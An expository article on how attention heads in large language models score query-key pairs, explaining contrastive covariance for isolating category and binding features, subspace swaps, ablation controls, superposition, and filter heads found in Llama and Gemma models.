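# Category features and binding features in the attention of large language models

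## How an attention head decides which tokens to read

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts how the text continues. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture that most current models use. A transformer passes tokens through a stack of layers. Much of the computation handles one token at a time, and attention heads are the components that carry information from one token to another. At each token, a head scores that token and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights, and copies information mainly from the tokens with the largest weights.

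Anyone with access to a model can print these weights and see, for example, that a head at the end of a prompt puts most of its weight on the word "peach". The weights do not show which property of "peach" produced the high score. Researchers have identified two kinds of property, or feature, that often produce high scores: the category an item belongs to (a peach is a fruit), and the attribute that the text assigns to an entity (the jam is in box Z). Researchers dispute how far attention weights explain a model's output, but they can separately study where the scores come from, starting with the short calculation that produces them.

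### From token to copied value

The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of d numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads and of a feed-forward network, which processes one token at a time. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and information that one layer has added stays there until another layer removes it. After some layers, the vector at "peach" can therefore hold what kind of thing a peach is, or what stood near it in the text, as well as the identity of the word.

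Take one head, a token whose residual-stream vector is x, and an earlier token whose vector is y. The head has learned matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, and with them it computes

q = W_Q x,  k = W_K y,  v = W_V y.

The query q belongs to the token that reads, the key k belongs to the token it may read from, and the value v is the content available for copying. The query and key have d_head numbers each, far fewer than d. Elhage and colleagues give 64 or 128 as common values of d_head, compared with hundreds of residual stream dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

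The score of the pair, or attention logit, is

ℓ = q·k / √d_head.

The dot product q·k multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. It is large when both vectors are long and point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing directions. Some authors reserve the word "logit" for the product before the division. Vaswani and colleagues justified the divisor by reasoning that if the coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d_head, so its typical size is 8 with 64 dimensions. They suspected that scores of that size would leave the next step, the softmax, with gradients too small to learn from.

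The softmax turns the logits into positive weights that sum to one. The weight of token s is

a_s = exp(ℓ_s) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j),

where the sum runs over all the tokens that the head may read. Tokens further on in the text get a logit of minus infinity and hence a weight of zero. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave the weights as they are, because only the differences count. A token can thus gain weight without any change in its own logit, if the logits of its rivals fall. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, acknowledge this as a limit of their own method: an account of why one token scored high does not yet explain the attention pattern, which also depends on why the others scored low.

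Finally, the head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. It multiplies this sum by an output matrix W_O to get back to d numbers, then adds the result to the residual stream of the token that is reading. W_Q and W_K determine which tokens the head reads, while W_V and W_O determine what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations are separable, so a head can pick out a token by one property and copy another. For example, it might find the letter "Z" because it is linked to the jam, but copy only the letter.

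### One number, several possible reasons

If one substitutes the definitions of q and k into the dot product, the query and the key drop out of the formula:

q·k = xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y = xᵀ B y,  with B = W_Qᵀ W_K.

The score is a bilinear function of the two residual-stream vectors, meaning that it is linear in either one when the other is held fixed. B is a d × d matrix, but its rank, the number of independent directions it uses, is at most d_head, because the score is computed from a query and a key of that length. In the 2017 transformer, with d = 512 and d_head = 64, B has 262,144 entries and a rank of no more than 64. Most of what the residual stream contains therefore has no effect on the score. For example, any part of y that W_K maps to zero contributes nothing, even if it is important elsewhere in the model.

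Even within those few dimensions, it is hard to tell from a score what produced it. Suppose a head has only two dimensions and the query is (2, 1). The key (2, 0) gives 2×2 + 1×0 = 4, and the key (0, 4) gives 2×0 + 1×4 = 4. The softmax gives the two tokens exactly the same weight, though the first token's score comes entirely from the first coordinate and the second token's entirely from the second. If the first coordinate stood for "is a fruit" and the second for "comes early in the list", the head would have read the two tokens because of unrelated features, and nobody could tell this from the attention weights.

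Real heads can also attend to a token for several reasons at once. Kamath and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends at "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Because the attention score is bilinear, they could write each residual-stream vector as a sum of features and expand the score into one term for every pair of features. One large term paired "Mary" on the query side with "token after Mary" on the key side. Another paired "name of an aunt or uncle" on the query side with the same feature on the key side. The cross terms were weak, so at least two separate matches contributed to the same score. The researchers call even this description a dramatic oversimplification.

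In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) also point out that a single scalar conceals how two tokens interact. They propose studying the "QK space", the space of all possible interactions between a head's queries and keys, and finding the small parts of it that correspond to recognisable features.

The formula so far has no term for distance. Most current models add one through rotary position encoding, which *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls a core component of modern transformers. The model splits each query and each key into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The rotations don't change the lengths of the vectors. The score for a query at position i and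 a key at position j becomes qᵀ R^(j−i) k, where R is the rotation for one step, so position affects the score only through the difference j − i. The rank limit still holds, but the matrix between x and y now varies with the distance between the tokens.

This rotation disturbs a feature more when a faster-turning pair of coordinates carries it. In the standard setting, the fastest pair turns by one radian, about 57 degrees, per token, so two vectors that agree at distance zero point in nearly opposite directions when they are three tokens apart. The slowest pair turns by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian per token, or less than six degrees over a thousand tokens. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) measured the average length of the queries and keys in each pair in Gemma 7B, a Google model. The slow pairs had by far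 the greatest length throughout the model. The heads that relied on the fast pairs attended by position alone, for example always to the previous token. From these lengths, Barbero and colleagues conjecture that the slow pairs carry meaning. They also prove that pairs used this way cannot stay reliable over very long texts.

### Two running examples

Suppose a prompt lists a hammer, a peach, a bus and a violin, and then asks the model to find the fruit. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) uses many prompts of this kind. The model answers after the last token of the prompt, so the relevant query is the one at that token, and the relevant keys are those of the items in the list. The word "fruit" is not among the items, so for "peach" to outscore "bus", its key has to contain a category feature, something that peaches share with plums and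 pears but not with buses, and the query has to contain something that matches it. The model learned in training that a peach is a fruit, and this is true in every prompt, wherever the peach is in the list and whatever is next to it.

The other example comes from Lee and colleagues. A prompt states that the hat is in box O, the jam is in box Z, and so on through several more pairs, and then asks which box the jam is in. To find the answer, a head has to give "Z" more weight than the other letters, but category doesn't distinguish them because they are all box labels. The model also couldn't have learned in training that jam goes with Z, since that link holds only in this text and the next prompt may put the jam in box O. For a head at the last token to pick out "Z" directly, earlier layers must already have added something to the residual stream at "Z" that ties it to the jam, because the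 token's initial vector contains no information about jam. Representing which entity goes with which attribute in the current text is called binding. The added information could take several forms. It might identify Z as part of the second pair in the text, or it might identify the jam itself, and a head that used either one would show the same high weight on "Z".

### Tools for taking a score apart

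To tell such possibilities apart, we need a way to isolate part of a vector. A subspace is a set of directions within a larger space, like a line or a plane through the origin of ordinary three-dimensional space. The projection of a vector onto a subspace keeps the part of the vector that lies along those directions and discards the rest. For example, the projection of the key (0, 4) onto the first axis is (0, 0). A feature needs as many directions as its rank. The useful directions coincide with the coordinate axes in the toy example, but there is little reason to expect this in a trained model, so researchers have to find the directions. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or adds to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

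Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as U Σ Vᵀ, a sum of terms that each combine one direction from U, one direction from V, and a non-negative number, the singular value, that gives the strength of the pair. When the matrix describes interactions between queries and keys, the directions in U lie in query space and those in V lie in key space, so each term pairs a query direction with a key direction. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. Measured data rarely yield exact zeros, so Lee and colleagues count how many of the largest singular values are needed for their squares to reach 99% of the sum of all the squares. With singular values of 10, 3 and 0.1, the largest accounts for about 92% of that sum and the top two for more than 99.9%, so the rank by this rule is two. They apply the rule to a matrix that contrasts matched with mismatched query-key pairs.

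Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. Researchers use it mostly to plot high-dimensional vectors and see whether they form clusters. A direction with wide variation does not necessarily influence attention. If the keys vary widely along a direction in which the queries have no component, that direction adds nothing to any score.

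A cluster in a plot shows a correlation, but testing whether a subspace affects the model requires changing it. *Causal Abstraction* defines an interchange intervention as running the model on a base input while fixing an internal variable at the value it would take on a source input. Sen Sharma and colleagues do this with whole queries, for instance by moving the query from a prompt about fruit into a prompt about vehicles. They copy the query before the model applies the rotary encoding, so that the copy does not encode the query's old position.

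Two keys k_a and k_b can also be swapped only within a subspace. This replaces k_a with k_a + P(k_b − k_a) and k_b with k_b + P(k_a − k_b), where P is the projection onto the subspace. In the toy example, swapping the first coordinate turns the keys (2, 0) and (0, 4) into (0, 0) and (2, 4), and their scores change from 4 and 4 to 0 and 8. Swapping the second coordinate instead gives 8 and 0, which shows that the two keys' equal scores came from different coordinates.

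Ablation is a cruder method that removes a head's contribution and measures how much worse the model does. Researchers can set the head's output to zero or replace it with its average over a dataset. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes zeroing as a clear test of whether the model needs the head, and averaging as a way to reduce the risk of creating internal states that never arise in normal use. The choice sometimes matters little. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered performance on it by 40.6%, while replacing their outputs with averages lowered it by 36.3%. Ablating five random heads lowered it by about 6%, with a spread nearly as large as the effect. The random heads provide a baseline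 for the other two figures, since damaging any five heads might have lowered performance.

Mistakes in the code can also spoil an ablation. A model mixes the outputs of its heads through the output matrix, so a program that sets numbers to zero after this mixing removes parts of many heads' outputs at once. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares this error with the correct procedure on a copying task. The two procedures' estimates of the heads' effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

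For interventions on a subspace, the control is a random subspace of the same dimension, which plays the same role as the random heads. Any swap disturbs the key somewhat, so we can use the effect of a random swap to measure how much of the result comes from disturbance alone. This comparison is informative only while the subspace is small. In small heads trained for the experiment, Lee and colleagues found that the random swap became more effective as its dimension approached d_head, because it was replacing nearly the entire key.

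Even for a small subspace, the control is fairly easy to beat. Five random directions in a head of 128 dimensions capture on average 5/128, or about 4%, of a vector's squared length, whereas directions a researcher selects from the model's own activity usually capture much more. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which uses such a control in experiments on fine-tuning, acknowledges that a selected subspace may beat a random one because it carries the feature in question or merely because the model uses it heavily. The experiments did not include random subspaces that the model uses equally heavily, which would be needed to separate these explanations.

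## Isolating one feature by comparing matched and mismatched tokens

Before researchers can swap a feature between two tokens, they have to find the subspace that carries it. Lee and colleagues do this with contrastive covariance, which uses queries and keys together. They compare query-key pairs that match on a chosen property, such as a query for fruit and the key at "peach", with pairs that don't, such as the same query and the key at "bus". The directions in which the two sets differ are candidates for the feature. The method needs recorded queries and keys, but no training or existing dictionary of features. Principal component analysis of the keys works less well because it ignores the queries and doesn't show how many directions a feature takes up.

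### The outer product and its average

The dot product of a query and a key adds up the products of their matching coordinates. The outer product q kᵀ keeps those products separate and also includes the products of different coordinates. It is a table with d_head rows and d_head columns, whose entry in row a and column b is q_a k_b. For the query (2, 1) and the key (0, 4) from the earlier toy example, the rows are (0, 8) and (0, 4). The diagonal entries, 0 and 4, add up to the dot product. The 8 is off the diagonal, so it doesn't affect the score, but it shows that a large first coordinate in the query occurred with a large second coordinate in the key.

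In one pair this could be a coincidence. Over many pairs, the average of an entry is far from zero if the two coordinates tend to have the same sign or tend to have opposite signs, and close to zero if they are unrelated and each averages to zero.

Lee and colleagues call this average a covariance, although they do not first subtract the mean query and the mean key, as a covariance strictly requires. If every query contains a constant vector m and every key a constant vector n, the average contains the table m nᵀ regardless of what the prompts are about, and this table can easily be larger than the contribution from the property of interest. Computing the average separately for matched and mismatched pairs and subtracting one from the other removes the table, because it is equally large in both.

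The full procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a property that queries and keys can share, such as category.
2. Collect queries, and for each one take a key with the same value of the property and a key with a different value. Keep the other properties of the two keys the same.
3. Average the outer products over the matched pairs to get C⁺, and over the mismatched pairs to get C⁻.
4. Subtract: ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻.
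5. Apply singular value decomposition: ΔC = U Σ Vᵀ.
6. Take the rank r of ΔC from the 99% rule described earlier. The first r columns of U form a basis for the property in query space, and the first r columns of V form a basis for it in key space.

The sum of squared singular values in that rule equals the squared Frobenius norm of ΔC, which is the sum of its squared entries. The procedure produces two bases, one for queries and one for keys, because the same property can lie along different directions in each.

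Lee and colleagues sort pairs into sets by the property alone, regardless of attention score. Their plain-language summary, however, describes the comparison as one between a pair with a high attention score and a pair with a low one.

### The smallest case

Suppose a head has two dimensions and every item has two properties, z1 and z2, each of them a coin flip with the value +1 or −1. The query is (z1, z2). To isolate z1, we pair this query with the matched key (z1, z2) and the mismatched key (−z1, z2). The outer product with the matched key has the rows

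(z1², z1 z2) and (z1 z2, z2²).

The squares are always 1. The product z1 z2 is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so it averages to zero. C⁺ is therefore diag(1, 1), the matrix with 1 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With the mismatched key, the top left entry changes sign and C⁻ is diag(−1, 1). The difference is

ΔC = diag(1, 1) − diag(−1, 1) = diag(2, 0).

The singular values are 2 and 0, so the rank is one, and the basis is the first coordinate in both query space and key space. The head relies on z2 just as much as on z1, but z2 cancels out because it adds 1 to each key's score. Flipping z2 instead of z1 in the mismatched key would give diag(0, 2).

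The comparison fails to isolate one property if the mismatched key differs in other properties too. Suppose a researcher compares the right answer, which matches the query in both properties, with a key that has the wrong z1 and a random z2. Then C⁻ is diag(−1, 0) and ΔC is diag(2, 1). The squared singular values of ΔC are 4 and 1. The larger is only 80% of their sum, so the rule gives a rank of two, and the researcher would attribute to z1 a direction that belongs to z2.

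Careful pairing also keeps noise out of the estimate, which matters because the 99% rule tolerates very little. Suppose a head has 16 dimensions whose coordinates are independent with variance 1, and ΔC is estimated from 1,000 queries. If the two keys for each query differ at random in every coordinate, chance gives each entry of ΔC a variance of about 2/1,000, or about 0.5 in total over the 256 entries. The squared signal in the smallest case is 4, so noise would make up more than a tenth of the total, and the rule would count directions that contain only noise. If the two keys differ only in the sign of one coordinate, all of ΔC lies in a single column, and its rank is one however few queries there are.

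### Why the other property cancels

Lee and colleagues derive the same cancellation for properties with several coordinates. Let z1 now be a list of r1 numbers and z2 a list of r2 numbers. The residual-stream vector of item i is

x_i = A1 z1,i + A2 z2,i + A_y e_i + noise.

The matrices A1 and A2 place the two properties in the residual stream, and e_i encodes the item's payload, which is the content that the head should copy once it has found the item. The query comes from a vector that holds the properties of the wanted item, z1* and z2*, in a different arrangement:

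x_q = B1 z1* + B2 z2* + noise.

The derivation ignores the noise and assumes that keys carry no payload information, or W_K A_y ≈ 0. This gives

q = W_Q (B1 z1* + B2 z2*),  k = W_K (A1 z1 + A2 z2).

The outer product q kᵀ is then a sum of four terms, one for each way of combining a property in the query with a property in the key. The terms that combine z1* with z2, or z2* with z1, average to zero if the properties are independent of each other and have a mean of zero. The term that combines z2* with z2 may well have a large average. But the matched and the mismatched key have the same z2, so this average is the same in C⁺ and C⁻, and the subtraction removes it. What remains is

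ΔC = W_Q B1 M A1ᵀ W_Kᵀ,  with M = E[z1* z1*ᵀ] − E[z1* z1⁻ᵀ],

where E stands for the average and z1⁻ is the value of the property in the mismatched key.

If z1 consists of r1 independent signs, and the mismatched value is equally likely to be any of the other 2^r1 − 1 combinations, then M is the identity matrix multiplied by 2^r1 / (2^r1 − 1). This factor is 2 for one sign and 8/7 for three. M weights every coordinate of z1 equally, so ΔC has rank r1 as long as W_Q and W_K preserve all the coordinates. If a head loses a coordinate in its queries or keys, the rank is lower. The rank therefore measures how much of the property the head keeps, which may be less than the residual stream contains.

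Equal weights also have a drawback. When several singular values are the same, any rotation of the corresponding singular vectors is equally valid. The subspace is still well defined, but a single column of U or V need not represent any one coordinate of the property.

Some of the assumptions can be relaxed. The mixed terms cancel even without a mean of zero if z1 has the same average in the matched and mismatched keys. The keys can also contain a payload, provided that it is unrelated to the query and its classes are equally common in both sets.

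The independence assumption matters more. If z1 and z2 in the smallest case have a correlation of 0.5, the rows of ΔC are (2, 0) and (1, 0). The rank is still one and the key basis is still the first coordinate, but the query basis now points along (1, 0.5), so it includes z2 at half the weight of z1. The problem can be worse in natural text. If the fruits in a set of prompts were always at the start of the list, no key could have the wrong category and the right position, so the second step would be impossible.

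The queries also have to vary. If every query were the same vector q, each average would be q times the transposed mean key, and ΔC would equal q (k̄⁺ − k̄⁻)ᵀ, where k̄⁺ and k̄⁻ are the mean matched and mismatched keys. This matrix has rank one for any property, so its rank would be uninformative. The category experiments come close to this case because they build a separate matrix for each category that the prompts ask about.

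### What remains after the subtraction

Part of the argument holds without any of these assumptions. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-Δ*, use a related subtraction to steer a model's attention towards passages the user has marked. They record the key at an answer token in three versions of a prompt: the text alone, the text with a relevant question, and the text with an irrelevant question. They take the outer product of the plain version with each of the other two and average each product over the examples. They then subtract one average from the other and decompose the difference. They prove that a direction that behaves identically with both kinds of question contributes nothing to this difference, however strong it is in each average. The proof holds for any finite set of examples, however the vectors are distributed.

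The proof covers what the subtraction removes, but it doesn't guarantee that the rest is the property the researcher had in mind, because every systematic difference between the two sets remains. Practical success doesn't settle this either. When Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, had to name a person's occupation from a marked biography, its accuracy was 89.62% with the key-editing method of Ge and colleagues and 88.74% with an earlier method that decomposes the two averages separately. The gap is small, and the subtraction may account for only part of it, since the two methods also weight attention heads differently.

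ΔC reflects any property on which queries and keys vary together, even if that property doesn't affect the head's attention. Suppose the property sets the first coordinate of the query and the second coordinate of the key, so that q = (z1, 0) and k = (0, z1). The rows of ΔC are then (0, 2) and (0, 0), and its largest singular value is 2, as in the smallest case. But the dot product is zero for every pair, so the property has no influence on attention.

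The missing ingredient is alignment between the two bases. The diagonal entries of ΔC add up to the average difference between a matched and a mismatched score, before the division by √d_head. In terms of the decomposition, this sum is

σ_1 (u_1·v_1) + σ_2 (u_2·v_2) + …,

where σ_i is a singular value and u_i and v_i are its directions in query space and key space. A large singular value adds to the score difference only if its two directions point in similar ways. Lee and colleagues accordingly describe high scores as arising when the features of query and key align within the recovered subspaces. The singular values do not measure this alignment, so it needs a check of its own.

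### A head with known features

To test the method in a case where they knew the right answer, Lee and colleagues trained small models with a single attention head on a payload retrieval task. Each of 16 positions holds an item with two hidden properties, z1 and z2, and a payload from one of 10 classes. A selector vector contains the z1 and z2 of one item, and the model must output that item's payload. The head can succeed only by matching the selector's properties with those of the items, and guessing would be right 10% of the time.

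The residual stream had 32 dimensions and the head had 8 or 16. The properties were lists of signs in one version of the task and continuous values drawn from a Gaussian distribution in another. Accuracy reached 99%, except for continuous properties with the 8-dimensional head, where it was about 85%. Continuous values probably make the task harder because two items can have nearly the same properties, so a small error in the scores can favour the wrong one.

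Lee and colleagues then varied r1 and r2 and compared the ranks their method recovered with the ranks they had built in. These matched as long as r1 + r2 was no larger than d_head. When a property was made of three signs, and so had eight possible values, the vectors projected onto the recovered subspace formed eight clusters at the corners of a cube. When the properties were continuous, the projected vectors formed a round cloud, as expected from a Gaussian distribution.

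This is good evidence that the algebra still holds after training. The head had to learn W_Q and W_K, and it could have dropped some coordinates or mixed them beyond recovery. The evidence that the method suits real text is weaker. The task generates properties that are independent, have a mean of zero and enter the residual stream linearly. Category and position in a prompt template, or in a list written by a person, may meet none of these conditions.

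### Swapping the recovered subspace

The method gives a projection for the swap described in the previous section. If V_r contains the first r columns of V, the projection onto the property's subspace in key space is P = V_r V_rᵀ. The swap exchanges the projected part of the key between the correct item and a randomly chosen target item. If the subspace carries the property that the head uses, attention should move from the correct item to the target. The swap also checks for alignment, because in the example where the property had no influence on attention, exchanging the second coordinate of two keys leaves both scores at zero.

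The head in the smallest case shows how large an effect to expect. Let the query be (1, 1), the correct key (1, 1) and the target key (−1, −1). The dot products are 2 and −2, and after division by √2 the softmax gives the correct item 94% of the weight. Swapping only z1 turns the keys into (−1, 1) and (1, −1), which both score zero, so each item gets half the weight. Swapping both z1 and z2 exchanges the keys, and the target gets 94%. So even if the method isolates one property perfectly, swapping it should move only part of the attention when the head also uses another property.

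Lee and colleagues ran their swaps on 51,200 samples and compared them with swaps in random subspaces of the same dimension. Swaps in the recovered subspaces moved attention to the target item far more effectively, as long as the properties did not take up all of the head's dimensions.

Swaps can also push a model's internal vectors outside the range they occupy in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions often do this. Some of these shifts are harmless, for example when later weights are insensitive to the change. Others activate pathways that are normally dormant, and the resulting behaviour then reveals little about how the model usually works. The risk hardly arises in the retrieval task, because every combination of z1 and z2 is an ordinary item, so a key with a swapped z1 resembles keys the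 head was trained on. It is more serious in a language model, where a key that combines the category component of "peach" with everything else from "bus" may correspond to no word at all.

### Feature splits and superposition

Since the matrices A and B are known in the toy task, one can also look at how the head combines the properties. Write z* for the full list of properties in the query, with z1* and z2* one after the other, and z for the full list in the key. If we again ignore noise and payload, the dot product is

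q·k = z*ᵀ G z,  with G = Bᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K A,

where A = [A1 A2] and B = [B1 B2]. The interaction matrix G has r1 + r2 rows and as many columns. In the simplest head it is diagonal, which means that each coordinate in the query interacts only with the same coordinate in the key.

When there is room in the head, the interactions need not be this tidy. Lee and colleagues observed feature splits, in which the head spreads one coordinate over several interactions. For example, take two single-sign properties and let G have the rows (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1). For the query (1, 1), the key (1, 1) scores 2, the key (−1, 1) scores 1, the key (1, −1) scores −1 and the key (−1, −1) scores −2. The matching key scores highest, as it does for the other three queries. With signs, this holds whenever each diagonal entry of G is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its column. Within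 that limit, the extra interactions cause no retrieval errors, so training may not remove them. This may be why Lee and colleagues found no symmetry in G when the properties were signs, although the interactions were symmetric for continuous properties.

Contrastive covariance does not detect these extra interactions, which link z1 in the query to z2 in the key or the reverse, because such mixed terms average to zero in the derivation. They can still change the score of a single query-key pair. In the example, the key (−1, 1) scores 1, but the diagonal entries of G contribute 0. A researcher might therefore recover both properties correctly and still be unable to explain the attention on a particular token.

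The opposite difficulty arises when the head has too few dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies small networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, which it calls superposition. According to the paper, this compression makes the features interfere with each other, and the network has to filter out the interference with a nonlinear operation. In QK space, a head cannot avoid superposition if it uses every coordinate of both properties and r1 + r2 exceeds d_head. This is because the rank of G is at most d_head, but a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal would need a rank of r1 + r2.

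The smallest example is a head with one dimension and two single-sign properties. Its query is z1* + z2* and its key is z1 + z2, so every entry of G is 1. For the query with signs (1, 1), the matching key scores 4 and a key with one wrong sign scores 0, so the head can tell them apart. For the signs (1, −1), the query is zero, so every key scores zero and the head can't distinguish the matching key from the others.

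The method also fails here. Contrasting z1 appears to succeed, giving ΔC = 2 with rank one, but contrasting z2 gives the same result. The head has only one direction, so both properties get the same subspace, and a swap meant to move z1 also moves z2. In general, subspaces of dimension r1 and r2 inside a head must share at least r1 + r2 − d_head dimensions. For example, two six-dimensional properties in an eight-dimensional head share at least four. In the toy experiments, the recovered ranks became unreliable once r1 + r2 exceeded d_head.

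Nobody knows how often the heads of large models are in this situation. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, calculates how many relations between items a layer can store in its queries and keys. In one construction, each item's key is a random list of d_k signs, where d_k is the head's dimension, and each query is a copy of the key it should find. With 64 dimensions, the correct pair scores 64, while a wrong pair typically scores about 8 above or below zero. The dimension only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of items, so one head can handle far more items than it has dimensions. However, no item has a direction to itself, because each key overlaps slightly with all the others.

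Adler finds that when the residual stream also has fewer dimensions than there are items, interference grows with the number of relations assigned to each head, and many small heads can then outperform a few large ones with the same total dimension. He also points out that the number of relations a trained model uses cannot be observed directly. Researchers using the method of Lee and colleagues therefore cannot directly check whether all the features a real head uses fit into its dimensions.

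There is some reason to expect the features a head relies on most to still be separable. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a different toy model, which can rearrange its features while the attention head learns. One run had 100 features in 50 dimensions, and the head had to attend whenever one of 20 specified feature pairs was present. Each of these pairs ended up with its own pair of singular vectors in the head's matrix W_Qᵀ W_K, and the features in them became nearly orthogonal to the rest. When a head had more features than dimensions, most singular vectors still lined up with a feature, and the least important features shared a pair. Franco and colleagues regard this as preliminary. If it carries over to language models, contrastive covariance should be more reliable for properties that influence a head more strongly.

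### Naming the property first

The method's main limit is that a person has to name a property and know its value for each query and key before averaging. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest decomposing QK space without human supervision as a next step. They expect difficulties with features of different ranks, and with separate components that lead the head to the same token and so are hard to tell apart by where the head attends.

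In the smallest case, a researcher who had thought only of z1 would find a rank of one and a swap that moves attention, but only up to half the weight. This limit would suggest that the head also uses another property, without showing that the property is z2.

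## Features for category: finding the fruit in a list

In many programming languages, the function *filter* takes a list and a predicate, a condition that is true or false of each item, and returns the items for which the condition is true. With the list hammer, peach, bus, violin and the predicate "is a fruit", it returns the peach. Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that language models have learned a counterpart to this function. In their account, the model first adds information about each item to that item's residual stream, then selects the items that meet the predicate, and finally puts the result into the form that the question requires, such as a word, a letter or a number. They study the selection step and attribute it to filter heads, which are attention heads that encode the predicate in their queries and attend to the items that meet it.

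Most of their experiments use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta with 80 layers (Llama-70B for short).

### Moving a query between prompts

In the main experiment, Sen Sharma and colleagues transplant a query from one prompt, the source, into another, the destination. In the source prompt, the model has to find the fruit among a cherry, a knife, pants and an ambulance. In the destination prompt, it has to find the vehicle among a binder, a peach, a watch, a scooter and a phone. Without intervention, it answers "cherry" and "scooter". The researchers record a head's query at the last token of the source prompt. They then run the model on the destination prompt, but replace the same head's query at the last token with the recorded one. All the keys still come from the destination prompt.

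In head 19 of layer 35, the attention moves from the scooter to the peach. The source prompt doesn't mention a peach and the destination prompt doesn't ask for fruit, so the transplanted query must contain something about fruit that matches the key at "peach". The choice of prompts excludes some simpler explanations. The two lists never share an item. When the researchers score the experiment, the source answer, the destination answer and the item the transplant should select are always three different words, so a query that merely made the model repeat the source answer would fail.

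Shifting one head's attention often leaves the model's answer unchanged, because the other heads still have their queries for a vehicle and some can compensate. The researchers therefore looked for a set of heads that would change the answer when all of the heads' queries were replaced together.

### Selecting the heads

They gave every head a mask value m, which is 1 if the transplant includes the head and 0 if it doesn't. The head's query at the last token becomes

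q = m q_source + (1 − m) q_destination.

An optimiser adjusts all the mask values together, using 1,024 examples, to minimise

L = −logit(target) + average logit of the other items + λ Σ m.

"Logit" here means the score the model gives a possible next token before the final softmax. The target is the item in the destination list that meets the source predicate. The first two terms favour masks that make the model answer "peach" rather than another item in the list. The last term adds a penalty of λ for every head in the mask, so the optimiser keeps a head only if it contributes enough to the change. The best value of λ was 0.02, which left 79 heads, less than 2% of the model's total. Most of them were in the middle layers. Smaller values kept heads that made the transplant less reliable, and larger values removed heads it needed.

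This loss doesn't refer to attention patterns, so the optimiser could have selected heads that influence the answer in some other way. But in the examples that Sen Sharma and colleagues show, the combined attention of the 79 heads falls on the items that meet the predicate. The researchers also tried selecting 79 heads by their attention patterns alone, or by the effect of replacing each head's query individually. Both sets had less joint influence on the answer. Individual heads differ widely in their influence. Replacing the query of head 19 in layer 35 raised the target's logit by 3.55 on average and the next strongest head raised it by 1.35, while many others raised it by less than 0.1.

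The causality score measures the joint effect as the share of prompt pairs in which the transplant makes the target the most probable of the items in the destination list. Most scores come from 512 pairs, all of which the model answers correctly without intervention. A transplant that does nothing scores 0 rather than chance level, because the model would still answer "scooter". Replacing the queries of 79 random heads also scores 0.

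For the main results, the researchers replace the queries at the last two tokens, the word "Answer" and the colon after it, because the model may already begin to select an item at "Answer", and attention at the colon could then retrieve the old result from there. This precaution matters little, since replacing only the query at the colon gives 0.819 for categories of object, compared with 0.863 for both tokens.

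### Which conditions carry over

Sen Sharma and colleagues selected heads in each model using questions about object categories, such as fruit or vehicle. They then tested the same heads under other conditions and found the following causality scores. A dash means they report no score.

| Condition in the question | Llama-70B | Gemma-27B | Gemma-9B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category of object | 0.863 | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.826 |
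| Profession of a person | 0.836 | 0.770 | 0.828 | 0.756 |
| Nationality of a person | 0.504 | 0.305 | – | – |
| Nationality, after a reminder | 0.625 | 0.404 | 0.387 | 0.525 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.576 | 0.410 | – | – |
| Country of a landmark, after a reminder | 0.670 | 0.455 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Rhyme with a word | 0.041 | 0.018 | – | – |

The heads work almost as well for "is an actor" as for "is a fruit", though no questions about people were used to select them. Scores are lower for nationality and landmarks. Adding a reminder before the list, such as "Recall the nationality of these people:", raises these scores by 12 and 9 points in Llama-70B. The reminder can only help by changing what the model adds to the names' residual streams or the query it later uses to search them. The researchers favour the first explanation, that filter heads work better when the items already hold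 the relevant fact. If so, the lower scores are partly due to the keys, and a better query would not fix that part.

For rhymes, the transplant almost never works. The model answered all of these prompts correctly before the intervention, so it must have a way to find rhymes that doesn't depend on these queries. Attention plots for questions about the number of letters or alphabetical order also lack the usual pattern. This doesn't rule out other heads that select words by sound or spelling, because the optimiser searched only for heads that select objects by category.

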